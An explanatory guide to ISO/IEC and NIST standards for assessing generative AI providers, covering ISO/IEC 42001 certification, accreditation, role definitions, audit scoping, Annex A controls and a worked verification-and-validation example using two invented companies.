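# ISO and NIST standards for assessing generative AI providers

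## What the standards are and how an assessment works

Two sets of documents are the usual basis for assessing a company that develops or offers generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a prompt). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write one set jointly, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the other. The main ISO/IEC document, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI, and independent auditors certify organisations that meet them. NIST's main document, the AI Risk Management Framework, provides guidance on managing AI risks and has no official certification.

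Narrower documents cover risk, effects on people, testing and the competence of auditors. Most of them address AI in general, but NIST AI 600-1 (2024) and a few ISO/IEC drafts specifically address generative AI. None of these documents is itself a law. Providers adopt them because a customer or contract requires it, or because a regulator refers to them.

### The bodies behind the documents

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations based in Geneva. IEC covers electrical and electronic technologies and ISO covers most other fields, as Anda Bologa explains in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The two work together on information technology. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the British Standards Institution (BSI).

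The joint committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42. The governing boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal for it in November 2017, and it first met in April 2018, according to a history published by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ANSI runs its secretariat, according to ISO. SC 42 works on terminology, data quality, trustworthiness, governance and testing. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries attended the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore.

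ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment (CASCO), which dates from 1970, writes the general rules for checking whether anything meets a standard, including laboratories, fire extinguishers and AI. SC 42 supplies the AI-specific content. The two committees share a working group on assessment schemes for AI systems, the subject of the draft standard ISO/IEC 42007.

Neither committee inspects companies. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page, ISO does not issue certificates, so anyone who wants one must go to an outside certification body. "ISO-certified" therefore means that another organisation did the audit, and it is useful to know which one.

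NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, took 18 months to write its *AI Risk Management Framework*, with contributions from more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. A separate unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), focuses on evaluating advanced models, and the NIST AI 800 series is largely its work. The center was the US AI Safety Institute until mid-2025, according to an unsigned reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*.

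On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems, numbered in a new series, SP 2400 (NIST, 2026). The draft uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where NIST used to write "AI", a change that matters to anyone searching its catalogue. Comments close on 18 December.

### Requirements, guidance and voluntary frameworks

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to fulfil if it claims to conform to the document. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can decide against and still conform. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect people, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how to do it. An auditor can therefore record a nonconformity (an unfulfilled requirement) if the organisation has done no assessment, but not if it has done one using a sensible method other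 than the one in ISO/IEC 42005.

This follows from the definitions in ISO/IEC 17000, CASCO's vocabulary standard, which defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Both definitions appear in ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early public draft of what became the 42007 project. A certificate is a statement that someone has shown the requirements to be fulfilled. Pure guidance contains nothing that an organisation could fail to fulfil, so an auditor has nothing to decide. The 2024 draft describes itself as pure guidance, with no "shall" provisions of its own.

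A requirement needs measurable terms as well as the word "shall". The drafters listed 25 properties of AI systems that a scheme might cover, from accuracy to verifiability, and warned that a property would probably have to come off the list if nobody could describe it in measurable terms. The list includes truthfulness, but an assessor could do little with "the model shall be truthful" until someone had fixed the questions to ask, the scoring method and the passing score.

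ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* are both voluntary, but in different senses, which causes confusion. No company has to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but any company that claims to meet it must satisfy its requirements. The NIST framework is voluntary in a stronger sense, because each organisation selects from its outcomes and actions for managing risk to suit its own goals and priorities. Bologa notes that the framework has no official certification comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. A consultancy can still review a provider against the framework and write a report, but it has to decide for itself what counts as good enough.

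Advice can become a requirement through a contract or regulation, both of which ISO counts among the places where requirements can be stated. If a hospital's contract obliges a chatbot supplier to carry out 20 named actions from NIST AI 600-1, an assessor can check each action. The assessor is then checking conformity with the contract, so any resulting statement should name the contract's terms rather than claim "NIST compliance".

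### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

The thing being assessed, which ISO/IEC 17000 calls the object, can be a product, a process, a service, a system, a person, an organisation or a claim. The method depends on the object. Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object, usually in a laboratory. Inspection checks a product against set criteria. In an audit, auditors examine an organisation's records, interview its staff and sample its work to see whether the organisation does what a standard requires.

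Assessments also differ in who carries them out:

- In a first-party assessment the developer or provider assesses its own work and declares the result. A model developer's internal red team, a group that tries to make the model fail or cause harm, does first-party testing.
- In a second-party assessment someone with a direct interest in the system does the work. A bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it is an example.
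- In a third-party assessment the assessor is independent of both the supplier and the customer.

Only third-party assessment can lead to certification. Certification also requires a decision on whether stated requirements are met, so an outside firm's red-team report that only lists failures is third-party work but not a certificate.

A customer who relies on a certificate is trusting the certification body that issued it, and accreditation exists to support that trust. An accreditation body examines a certification body and formally states that it is competent and impartial. For AI management systems, the policies and processes by which an organisation governs its AI, the chain looks like this:

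accreditation body → certification body → AI provider → customer

The accreditation body judges the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and against ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. ISO/IEC (2025) lists both certification bodies and accreditation bodies as users of 42006. The certification body then audits the provider against ISO/IEC 42001, and the provider shows the certificate to its customers.

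CEPA reports that in January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited BSI as the first certification body under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme. The article lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies that hold certificates for the standard.

An accreditation body assesses whether a certification body is competent, but does not repeat its audits. A certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope, and Bologa points out that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations. A customer has no auditor of its own, so it has to check whether the product it is buying falls within the certificate's scope. It should also check that the certification body is accredited, since a firm can sell certificates without accreditation.

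### The main documents and their status

An ISO/IEC text passes through several stages, and its reference number shows which one it has reached. "AWI" marks an approved work item, a project that the committee has registered. A committee draft may follow, and then a draft international standard ("DIS"), which the national members vote on. To pass, it needs the support of 75% of the members voting, as does the final draft (ISO, 2026). Some texts become technical specifications ("TS"), which ISO uses for subjects still under development. "DTS" marks a draft technical specification.

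Progress on the testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, has been uneven. ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025. Part 3, on verification and validation, reached the stage for final texts on 6 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, but ISO/IEC (2026) was still selling it as a draft in August. ISO/IEC registered part 7, on red-teaming, in April 2025, and DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item on its *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* page in late August 2026. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, covers systems that generate text from text prompts. ISO/IEC listed it in June 2026 as a newly registered project with a working draft.

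Some entries in the table rely on secondary sources. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* gives the publication date of the risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) cites the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 42005. The ISO/IEC 42007 draft was out for a members' vote in June 2026. For drafts, the table gives the month of the latest record, because their status can change after that.

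| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 | Requires or advises | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | December 2023 | Published, first edition | Requires, with some guidance | Any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services |
| ISO/IEC 42005, AI system impact assessment | 2025 | Published | Advises | Organisations that study how an AI system may affect people and society |
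| ISO/IEC 42006, bodies that certify AI management systems | July 2025 | Published, first edition | Requires | Certification bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 42007, assessment schemes for AI systems | None yet | Draft, at members' vote (June 2026) | Advises | Those who write and run assessment schemes |
| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management | February 2023 | Published | Advises | Organisations that manage AI risks |
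| ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terminology | 2022 | Published | Defines terms | Users and writers of the other standards |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview of testing | November 2025 | Published | Requires and advises | Testers of AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | None yet | Late draft (August 2026) | Advises | Organisations that develop, deploy or use AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red-teaming | None yet | Early project (August 2026) | Advises | Testers of all types of AI system |
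| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, generative text systems | None yet | Early project (June 2026) | Is to require and advise | Assessors of text-to-text generative AI |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | Current, revision in progress (August 2026) | Advises | Organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI |
| NIST AI 600-1, Generative AI Profile | 26 July 2024 | Published | Advises | Organisations that manage generative AI risks |
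| NIST AI 800 series | First draft July 2024 | Separate reports and drafts, each with its own status | Advises | Developers and evaluators of advanced models |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the published texts that sets requirements for the provider as an organisation, which is why providers' certificates cite it rather than the others. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditor. TS 42119-2 covers testing, and its abstract describes a method for choosing test techniques according to a system's risks but does not set a minimum score for models.

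The gap is widest for generative AI. The ISO/IEC testing text for it, part 8, is at an early stage and builds on part 7, which is also unfinished. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that China and several other countries are drafting an international standard on responding to the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. China's market regulator described it as the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The proposed standard is titled as guidance, so auditors probably won't be able to certify against it either.

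### How an organisation works and what a model does

An ISO/IEC 42001 assessment covers how an organisation works rather than what its models do. A certified provider has shown an auditor that it has a process for finding and managing the risks of its AI. Bologa notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Such a grade would show a buyer how well the model did at the task, but not whether anyone at the company is responsible for dealing with a failure.

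The people who drafted the 2024 text on assessment schemes disagreed about how much weight to give to assessing the organisation. Some wanted schemes to concentrate on the AI system itself. They objected that under a management system standard the organisation defines its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and the result may fall below what others would accept. Others thought certifying both the system and the organisation behind it was the strongest basis for trust.

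The objection is serious for generative AI, since two providers could hold the same certificate while tolerating quite different rates of harmful output. But test results are also limited, because they describe only the version of the model that was tested, and providers often change their models, filters and instructions, sometimes without announcing it. A customer who relies on earlier results needs some reason to believe that the provider tests again after each change and acts on what it finds, and only an examination of the organisation can provide that.

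## Deciding what is assessed and which role the provider holds

The first steps in an assessment are to decide what the assessors will examine and what part the company plays in making, selling or using the AI. Both decisions affect which requirements apply. A company can also make its result look better than it is by choosing a scope that leaves out weak areas.

Take two invented companies. Company A has 40 people in AI life-cycle work, from collecting data to retiring old models. It trains its own text model and sells it both as a chatbot and through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its output. Company B builds a service on A's API that answers policyholders' questions for insurers. The supply chain looks like this:

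Company A → Company B → insurer → policyholder

### The roles in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC (2022) sets out six roles in ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard: provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authorities. ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications, explains what most of them do and when. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 5339* (2024) is an identical edition of that guide. Together with guides from certification firms, it gives these descriptions:

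- An **AI producer** takes products or services that rely on AI from design through development and testing to deployment. The role spans the whole life cycle, including decisions to start and retire a system. Developers, who build and test models and systems before release, come under this heading and can be employees, contractors or partners.
- An **AI provider** offers products or services that use AI systems. A platform provider supplies the means for others to produce AI. A product or service provider offers something that people can use directly or build into a larger system.
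- An **AI customer** uses an AI product or passes it on to users, and has a business relationship with the provider. Users need no such relationship. The insurer is B's customer, while the policyholder is only a user.
- An **AI partner** provides services to the producer or provider, for example by supplying data. Pivot Point Security (2025) also lists evaluators and auditors here, so a firm that assesses A has a role of its own.
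- An **AI subject** is a person or group whose data the system processes or whom its results affect.

Relevant authorities are policymakers and regulators. A company's roles depend on the system, and it can hold several at once. For example, company A is the producer and provider of its own model, but if its engineers use another firm's coding assistant, it is a customer for that assistant.

The line between a platform provider and a product or service provider is unclear for a company like A, which sells a model through an API. Sensiba's *Understanding AI Roles to Promote ISO 42001 Compliance* describes a platform provider as supplying infrastructure or services that others need to produce AI products, which fits A. *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), a guide from the certification body Schellman, gives examples such as Amazon SageMaker, on which customers build,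 train and deploy models. A resembles these platforms only if its customers can train models on its service. A can safely record itself as a product or service provider, and should add the platform role if it meets that condition.

It is also debatable whether B is a producer. B designs, tests and deploys a service that uses an AI system, so it meets the wording of the definition even though it has never trained a model. Schellman calls a firm that builds OpenAI's technology into its own services both a customer and a provider, and does not mention the producer role. Schellman's later guide, *ISO 42001* (2026), describes a producer as a company that designs and trains models, which would exclude B.

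The literal reading seems safer for an assessment because B writes the model's instructions, chooses the documents it uses and decides when the service is ready for release, and nobody else in the chain can account for that work.

These definitions date from July 2022. A draft amendment, which DIN describes as adding terms for generative AI, went to a vote between August and November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO lists it and a second amendment as still in development. Contracts that use ISO roles should therefore cite the edition.

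### Why the roles come before the scope

ISO/IEC 42001 is for sale, but its official preview includes clause 4 in full. Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and to determine its roles with respect to them (ISO/IEC, 2023). Clause 4.3 requires it to set and document the boundaries of its management system, taking into account the issues it identified under 4.1 and the requirements of interested parties, such as customers and regulators. An organisation can therefore hardly set these boundaries before it has done what 4.1 requires, although the standard's introduction says that the order of the clauses does not dictate the order of the work.

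The provider's role matters in practice because, according to a note to clause 4.1, roles can determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent. Schellman's 2026 guide says providers and developers have to assess risks such as biased algorithms, the origin of training data and inputs designed to trick the model. Users have to assess over-reliance on the output, discriminatory results in areas such as lending or hiring, and suppliers that disclose too little. A company that mistakes its role may therefore assess the wrong risks.

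Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a company to include every role it holds in the scope of its management system, although the same guide says it does. The standard defines the "organization" as only the part of a larger entity that falls within that scope, and "top management" as the people who run that part. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the organisation can be a single department.

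### The same companies in other vocabularies

NIST uses the term "AI actors" for the people and organisations involved in an AI system's life cycle, and groups them by task, such as design, development, deployment or impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to NIST's framework on this point and includes many of the same tasks in its list of producers. NIST's groups are more useful for dividing work than for classifying a company, because A's 40 people would fall into several of them.

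The EU AI Act classifies organisations by their legal position. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a provider as one that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This definition covers only part of what ISO calls a producer. If a developer trained a model under contract for a telephone company that sold it under its own brand, the developer would be a producer under ISO's definition, but the telephone company would be the provider under the Act.

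The words "deployer" and "operator" also have different meanings in ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lists both among AI producers. Under the Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. "Operator" is the Act's collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and some others. The insurer is therefore a deployer under the Act, but a customer in ISO terms.

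*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry group BSA, divides a similar chain into developers, integrators and deployers.

| | ISO/IEC roles | NIST tasks | EU AI Act | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Producer and provider | Design, development, testing, deployment | Provider of the chatbot, and of the model if it is general-purpose | Developer |
| Company B | Customer of A; producer and provider of its own service | Development of the service, deployment, monitoring | Provider of its AI system | Integrator |
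| Insurer | Customer of B | Procurement, operation | Deployer | Deployer |
| Policyholder | User and subject | End user or affected individual | Not a deployer, if the use is personal | None |

B's position under the Act could change. A company that builds on someone else's model becomes a provider of that model only if it modifies it substantially, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires, so a company should record its role under each text separately.

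### Management system, AI system, model or claim

An assessor could examine A's management system, its model, its chatbot, or a claim A makes about the model or chatbot, and each choice supports a different conclusion. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes three things that people often call "the AI". A model is a mathematical representation at the core of an AI system. The system is the engineered whole that performs functions such as answering questions. An application packages those functions with other features for a particular use. A's trained network is a model, and the network with its filters and standing instructions is a system. B's service, with its login page, database of policies and route to a human adviser, is an application.

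An application's trustworthiness depends on the AI system inside it and on everything added around it. A good result for A's model therefore does not show that B's service is trustworthy. A good result for B's service is also weak evidence about the model, because B's filters may have caught the model's bad answers.

A claim is a narrower object of assessment. Suppose A advertises that its chatbot refuses 95% of requests for help with making weapons. An assessor could check the evidence for that figure without deciding whether 95% is enough, or whether the chatbot is safe in other respects. The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007, on assessment schemes, treated an AI system and a claim about it as distinct objects with separate requirements, but left open whether the standard would cover claims at all.

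They also warned that "validation" and "verification" have two meanings. In conformity assessment, both terms refer to ways of checking a claim, but in ISO/IEC 22989 they also refer to a stage in an AI system's life cycle. If A announces that its model "has passed validation", the announcement may mean only that its engineers have finished that stage.

Assessors have no agreed way to describe the AI system they are assessing. *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, BSI's proposal for a standard on this subject, says that descriptions now vary in structure, terms and detail, which makes results hard to compare. It adds that ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the object of an assessment. The proposed standard would set the minimum elements of a description, including the system's boundaries, intended purpose and operating context.

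### What a scheme should identify

Clause 9 of the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 lists what a scheme should identify. The scheme owner can name the systems the scheme covers, or set limits within which applicants describe their own. A later version, dated August 2026, was open for public comment in Germany until 3 November, and its wording may differ. The table applies the 2024 list to an assessment of A's chatbot.

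| Element in clause 9 | What to identify | Example for A's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The goals people have set for the system | Answer questions and draft text |
| Intended purpose, results and use | The purposes for which A designed, trained and tested it, its users and its limits | Office writing and research by adults; no medical or legal advice |
| Life-cycle stages | The stages that the scheme and this assessment cover | Verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring |
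| Components | Any parts to assess separately, if the scheme allows it | The model, the filters and the standing instructions, each with a version number |
| Management system | Any related management system | A's ISO/IEC 42001 system, with its scope |
| Inputs | The data sources, formats and quality checks to include | Prompts and uploaded files; training data excluded |
| Outputs | What the system produces, and who or what uses it | Text for a human reader; no actions in other software |
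| Properties | The characteristics to assess | Accuracy, robustness and security, with a measure for each |

Intended use is probably the hardest entry to write for a general text model. "General assistance" gives a tester no basis for choosing test questions, but a very narrow description can exclude much of what people do with the chatbot. The draft allows the description to take account of users' competence, including that of children and older people, and to state where the system should not be used. If A knows that many teenagers use its chatbot, describing the intended use as "for adults" is a poor reason to leave them out of the tests.

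The life-cycle entry matters just as much, because the drafters expected the certificate to name the stages that the assessment covered. In this example, a reader could see from the certificate that nobody had examined the design and development stage, when A trained the model.

### Scopes for companies A and B

For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, A should declare itself a producer and a provider, and a customer for any AI tools it buys. A defensible scope would read:

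> Data collection and preparation, training, testing, release, monitoring and retirement of Company A's text models, and their provision through its API and chatbot.

This scope covers all 40 people. A scope of "provision of AI chatbot and API services" would leave out 25 of them if those 25 collect data and train models in a separate research division, even though it mentions both products. The auditors would then have no reason to examine how A chooses its training data or who decides that a model is ready.

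A provider can choose such a scope in good faith. In Schellman's experience, companies usually draw the scope around the services they sell, because their customers ask for the certificate. A smaller scope can also shorten the audit.

Clause 4.3 does not forbid the narrower scope. But the "organization" is then only the product division, so the research division is in effect an outside supplier, and an auditor can ask how the product division oversees it. If Company A wants to certify one division first, it can avoid a misleading certificate by adding "excluding model training, which Company A's research division carries out" to the scope.

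B is a customer of A, and the producer and provider of its own service. Its scope could read:

> The assessment covers how Company B designs, tests, provides and monitors its question-answering service for insurers, including how it selects and oversees the external model that the service runs on.

B's scope should not include the training of A's model, over which B has no authority. Certifying "Company B's software platform, excluding third-party AI services" would be worse, since that excludes the only AI in the product. A scope limited to the AI tools that B's staff use would be accurate, but it would mislead insurers if B printed the certificate in a brochure for its service. Schellman advises firms in B's position to concentrate on the provider role, because that is the one their customers care about, and to use the standard's supplier controls to deal with the upstream company.

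A buyer can check either company's scope by listing the decisions that most affect the output, such as which data to use, how to instruct the model and whether to approve each release. The scope should cover the people who make those decisions, or the company should be able to show how it oversees them.

### What passes along the supply chain

B remains responsible for its own service even if A holds a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 lists managing the suppliers, partners and third parties that develop or provide AI as one of an organisation's crucial processes.

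According to Schellman's 2026 guide, providers have to tell downstream parties about a model's capabilities and limitations, and how people can override it. Customers should secure audit rights, incident notification and termination terms in their contracts. Auditors often find these provisions missing. CMS explains that the EU AI Act also legally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical information up to date for the companies that build on those models.

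B can answer several of its questions from A's documents. The scope of A's certificate shows whether it covers model training. If A shares its Statement of Applicability, B can see which controls A has adopted or left out, and why. The model's documentation should describe its intended uses, its known weaknesses and A's test results for a named version.

They cannot show how the model behaves once B has added its own instructions and the insurers' policy documents. A may have found that the model answers general questions accurately but not tested it on the exclusions in a travel policy. A also cannot assess what happens to a policyholder who gives up a valid claim because of a wrong answer. B has to test the service and assess its effects itself. It also has to test again when A changes the model, so it needs a contract term that requires A to announce changes.

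Information also has to get back to A, the company that trained the model. A policyholder who gets a wrong answer will probably complain to the insurer, which has a contract with B but not with A. A may never learn of the fault unless the insurer passes the complaint to B and B reports it to A.

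## Building a management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out its main requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Annex A lists controls, which are measures for treating risks, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing each one. The full text is public in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), India's unchanged adoption of the standard.

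ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, so a company that already meets one of these has done part of the work. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, which runs an in-house assistant built on language models, started by mapping the new standard onto its existing management systems. Its information security system already included a method for rating risks by likelihood and impact. A company that meets neither standard may first have to set up regular reviews and formal risk management, according to the AIQI Consortium.

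### What clauses 4 to 10 require

Clause 4 covers the organisation's context. Besides settling its roles and documenting its scope, company A has to identify the internal and external issues that affect its management of AI, and decide whether climate change is one of them. It also has to determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements its management system will address. The clause doesn't require a written list of interested parties, but A will find it hard to explain its scope to an auditor without one.

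Clause 5 covers leadership. Top management has to adopt an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. It also has to provide resources and assign responsibility for conformity and for reporting on how well the management system works. The main record is the policy, which staff must know about.

Planning, in clause 6, produces most of the paperwork. A has to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and define processes for assessing risks, treating them, and studying how its AI may affect people and society. It also sets objectives, which have to be measurable "if practicable", and decides who will do what and by when. The records include:

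- the risk assessment and risk treatment processes
- the risk treatment plan and the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls A has chosen
- the results of impact assessments
- the objectives

Management has to approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

Clause 7, on support, requires a provider to decide what skills its staff need and to keep evidence that they have them, such as training records or past work. The provider also has to control its documents so that, for example, a tester doesn't follow an outdated procedure.

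Clause 8 covers operation, in which A carries out its plans. A must keep the results of all its risk assessments, risk treatments and impact assessments, and enough other records to give confidence that its processes ran as planned. It must repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. The clause doesn't define "significant". A new model clearly counts, but a company that rewrites its chatbot's standing instructions every week needs its own rule for deciding which rewrites are significant.

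Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires A to decide what to measure, how and when, and to keep the results. A must also run internal audits, and its top management must review the system at planned intervals. Internal auditors must be impartial, which is difficult when most of the 40 people who know the product helped to build it. The standard allows an outside party to do the internal audit.

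Clause 10 deals with improvement. When A finds a nonconformity, meaning a requirement it hasn't fulfilled, it has to correct the problem and deal with the consequences. It then looks for the cause, checks whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, takes any action needed and reviews whether the action worked. A keeps records of the nonconformity, what it did about it and the result.

### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

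Annex A contains 38 controls in nine areas:

| Area | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, and its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Responsibilities, and a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing and people that AI systems rely on |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
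| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Development, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents and logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Information for users, reports of harm, notices of incidents, and reporting duties |
| A.9 Use of AI | 3 | Responsible use, and use as intended |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers and customers |

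Clause 6.1.3 requires a company to start from its own risks, decide how to treat each one and determine the controls it needs. The company then compares those controls with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any, and adds controls of its own if Annex A isn't enough. Each Annex A control contains the word "shall", but the annex states that organisations don't have to use all of them.

The Statement of Applicability records the outcome. It contains the necessary controls, with reasons for including or leaving out each one, and it should reflect every risk that the company has identified. An extract for company A might look like this:

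| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Adopted | The chatbot may invent facts |
| A.7.5 Data provenance | Adopted | A may train on text that it has no right to use |
| A.9.4 Intended use | Adopted for the chatbot; left out for services that customers build on the API | Customers run those services, and A limits their use by contract |
| A's own control: tests with dangerous requests before each release | Added | The model may help someone make a weapon, a risk that no Annex A control names |

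A statement that justifies all 38 controls as "best practice" is much less useful, because it doesn't show which risk each control is meant to treat.

A company can leave out controls, but it must still meet every requirement in the clauses. If it left out all four impact assessment controls in A.5, it would still have to carry out impact assessments, because clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 require them.

Control A.7.4 applies to data used to operate an AI system as well as data used to develop one, so Company B cannot justify excluding all of A.7 just because it trains no models. B's service uses the insurers' policy documents to answer questions, and an outdated document will produce wrong answers however good the model is.

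### The controls that matter most to a generative AI provider

Control A.7.5 requires a process for recording the provenance of data, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. According to Annex B, the record can include who created, changed, checked or transferred the data. A separate record for every web page is probably impractical for a model trained on a large part of the web. A provider could instead record each source and batch, with the date of collection, the licence and the filters it applied.

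Control A.7.5 requires a process for recording where data came from, but it doesn't forbid data of unknown origin. A provider could list a dataset's origin as unknown, train on it and still conform, so a reviewer should read some of the entries as well as the procedure.

A.6.2.5 requires a deployment plan and a check before release that the system meets the appropriate requirements. Annex B suggests release criteria such as passed tests, target scores, user testing and management approval. It also advises organisations to consider whether they deploy components separately, as chatbot providers often do. A new filter or a change to the standing instructions can affect answers as much as a new model can, so A's plan should cover all three.

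The monitoring control, A.6.2.6, requires the company to define what the system needs while in operation. Its minimum list (monitoring, repairs, updates and support) is only a recommendation, because it follows the word "should". An auditor who finds no monitoring at all would do better to cite clause 8.1, which requires the company to monitor whether its controls work.

Annex B's guidance on monitoring also fits older kinds of AI better than chatbots. Its example tasks are classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction, but not generating text. Its worked example is the F1 score, which measures how well a system sorts items into categories. Its example attacks are corrupting the training data, stealing the model, and model inversion, which extracts information about the training data. It doesn't mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions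 in text that the model will read. These are only examples, but a provider that copies them will miss some of its main risks. TVS SCS UK chose its own metrics for its assistant and describes them as a starting point for other measures of performance and safety.

Under A.6.2.8, a company decides when to log events, but it must do so at least while the system is in use. Logs can include the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. For a chatbot, that data is users' messages, which may contain medical or financial details, so the company has to balance traceability against privacy. The company should also log the versions of the model, filters and instructions behind each answer, so that it can tell which version caused a complaint.

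A.8.2 requires providers to give users the information they need. Annex B suggests telling them that they are dealing with an AI system, what it is for, how accurate it is, and how and when to override it. A.8.3 requires a way for people to report harm, which could be a button beside each answer, and A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. If A's own tests show that most mistakes involve long documents, a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" does little to meet A.8.2.

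Controls A.10.3 and A.10.4 cover suppliers and customers. If a supplier's model doesn't perform as intended, Annex B advises the company to require the supplier to take corrective action. A small firm like B may have little power to insist on this, so it needs a fallback, such as blocking certain questions or switching to another model. Annex B also describes telling customers the limits of a model's valid uses as a way to treat a risk, because customers can then treat the risk themselves.

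### Verification and validation at company A

Of the controls, A.6.2.4 relates most directly to a model's behavior. It requires the company to define and document measures for verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use), and to specify criteria for using them. Annex B suggests covering test methods, the choice of test data and how well they represent the intended use, release criteria, and acceptable error rates.

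Suppose A's risk assessment finds that the chatbot sometimes invents passages when people ask about documents they have uploaded. A sets an objective that no more than 2% of such answers should contain a claim that the document doesn't support, and writes this procedure:

> Before Company A releases any change to the model, filters or standing instructions, its test team asks the chatbot 1,000 questions about documents of the kinds and lengths that users can upload. Two reviewers who did not work on the change mark each answer. If more than 2% of answers contain an unsupported claim, Company A does not release the change.

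In March the team tests version 3.1. The test record lists the date, the version of each component, the questions, the answers and the reviewers' marks. It shows that 14 answers (1.4%) contain unsupported claims, and the head of testing approves the release.

In May the product team raises the upload limit from 50 pages to 300. Nobody runs the test, because the procedure doesn't cover upload limits. In June several users report invented passages in long contracts. The test team asks 200 questions about long documents and finds unsupported claims in 26 answers, or 13%.

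This is a nonconformity because clause 8.1 requires A to control planned changes, and A made this one without checking its effect. Following clause 10.2, A restores the 50-page limit that day and warns the users affected. It traces the cause to the procedure's list of changes, which omitted input limits. It finds that the API has the same gap and adds input limits to the list. Version 3.2 then produces unsupported claims in 3 of 200 answers about long documents, or 1.5%, and A raises the limit again. Three months later, an internal auditor checks that A has tested every later change to an input limit.

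A much weaker procedure could also pass:

> The test team evaluates each major release with suitable questions. The product lead approves it if no more than 15% of answers are seriously wrong.

In this version, one engineer writes 50 questions, judges 6 of the answers to be seriously wrong and records a serious-error rate of 12%. The product lead approves the release, and management accepts the remaining risk. The company has documented its measures, specified criteria, kept a record and obtained approval.

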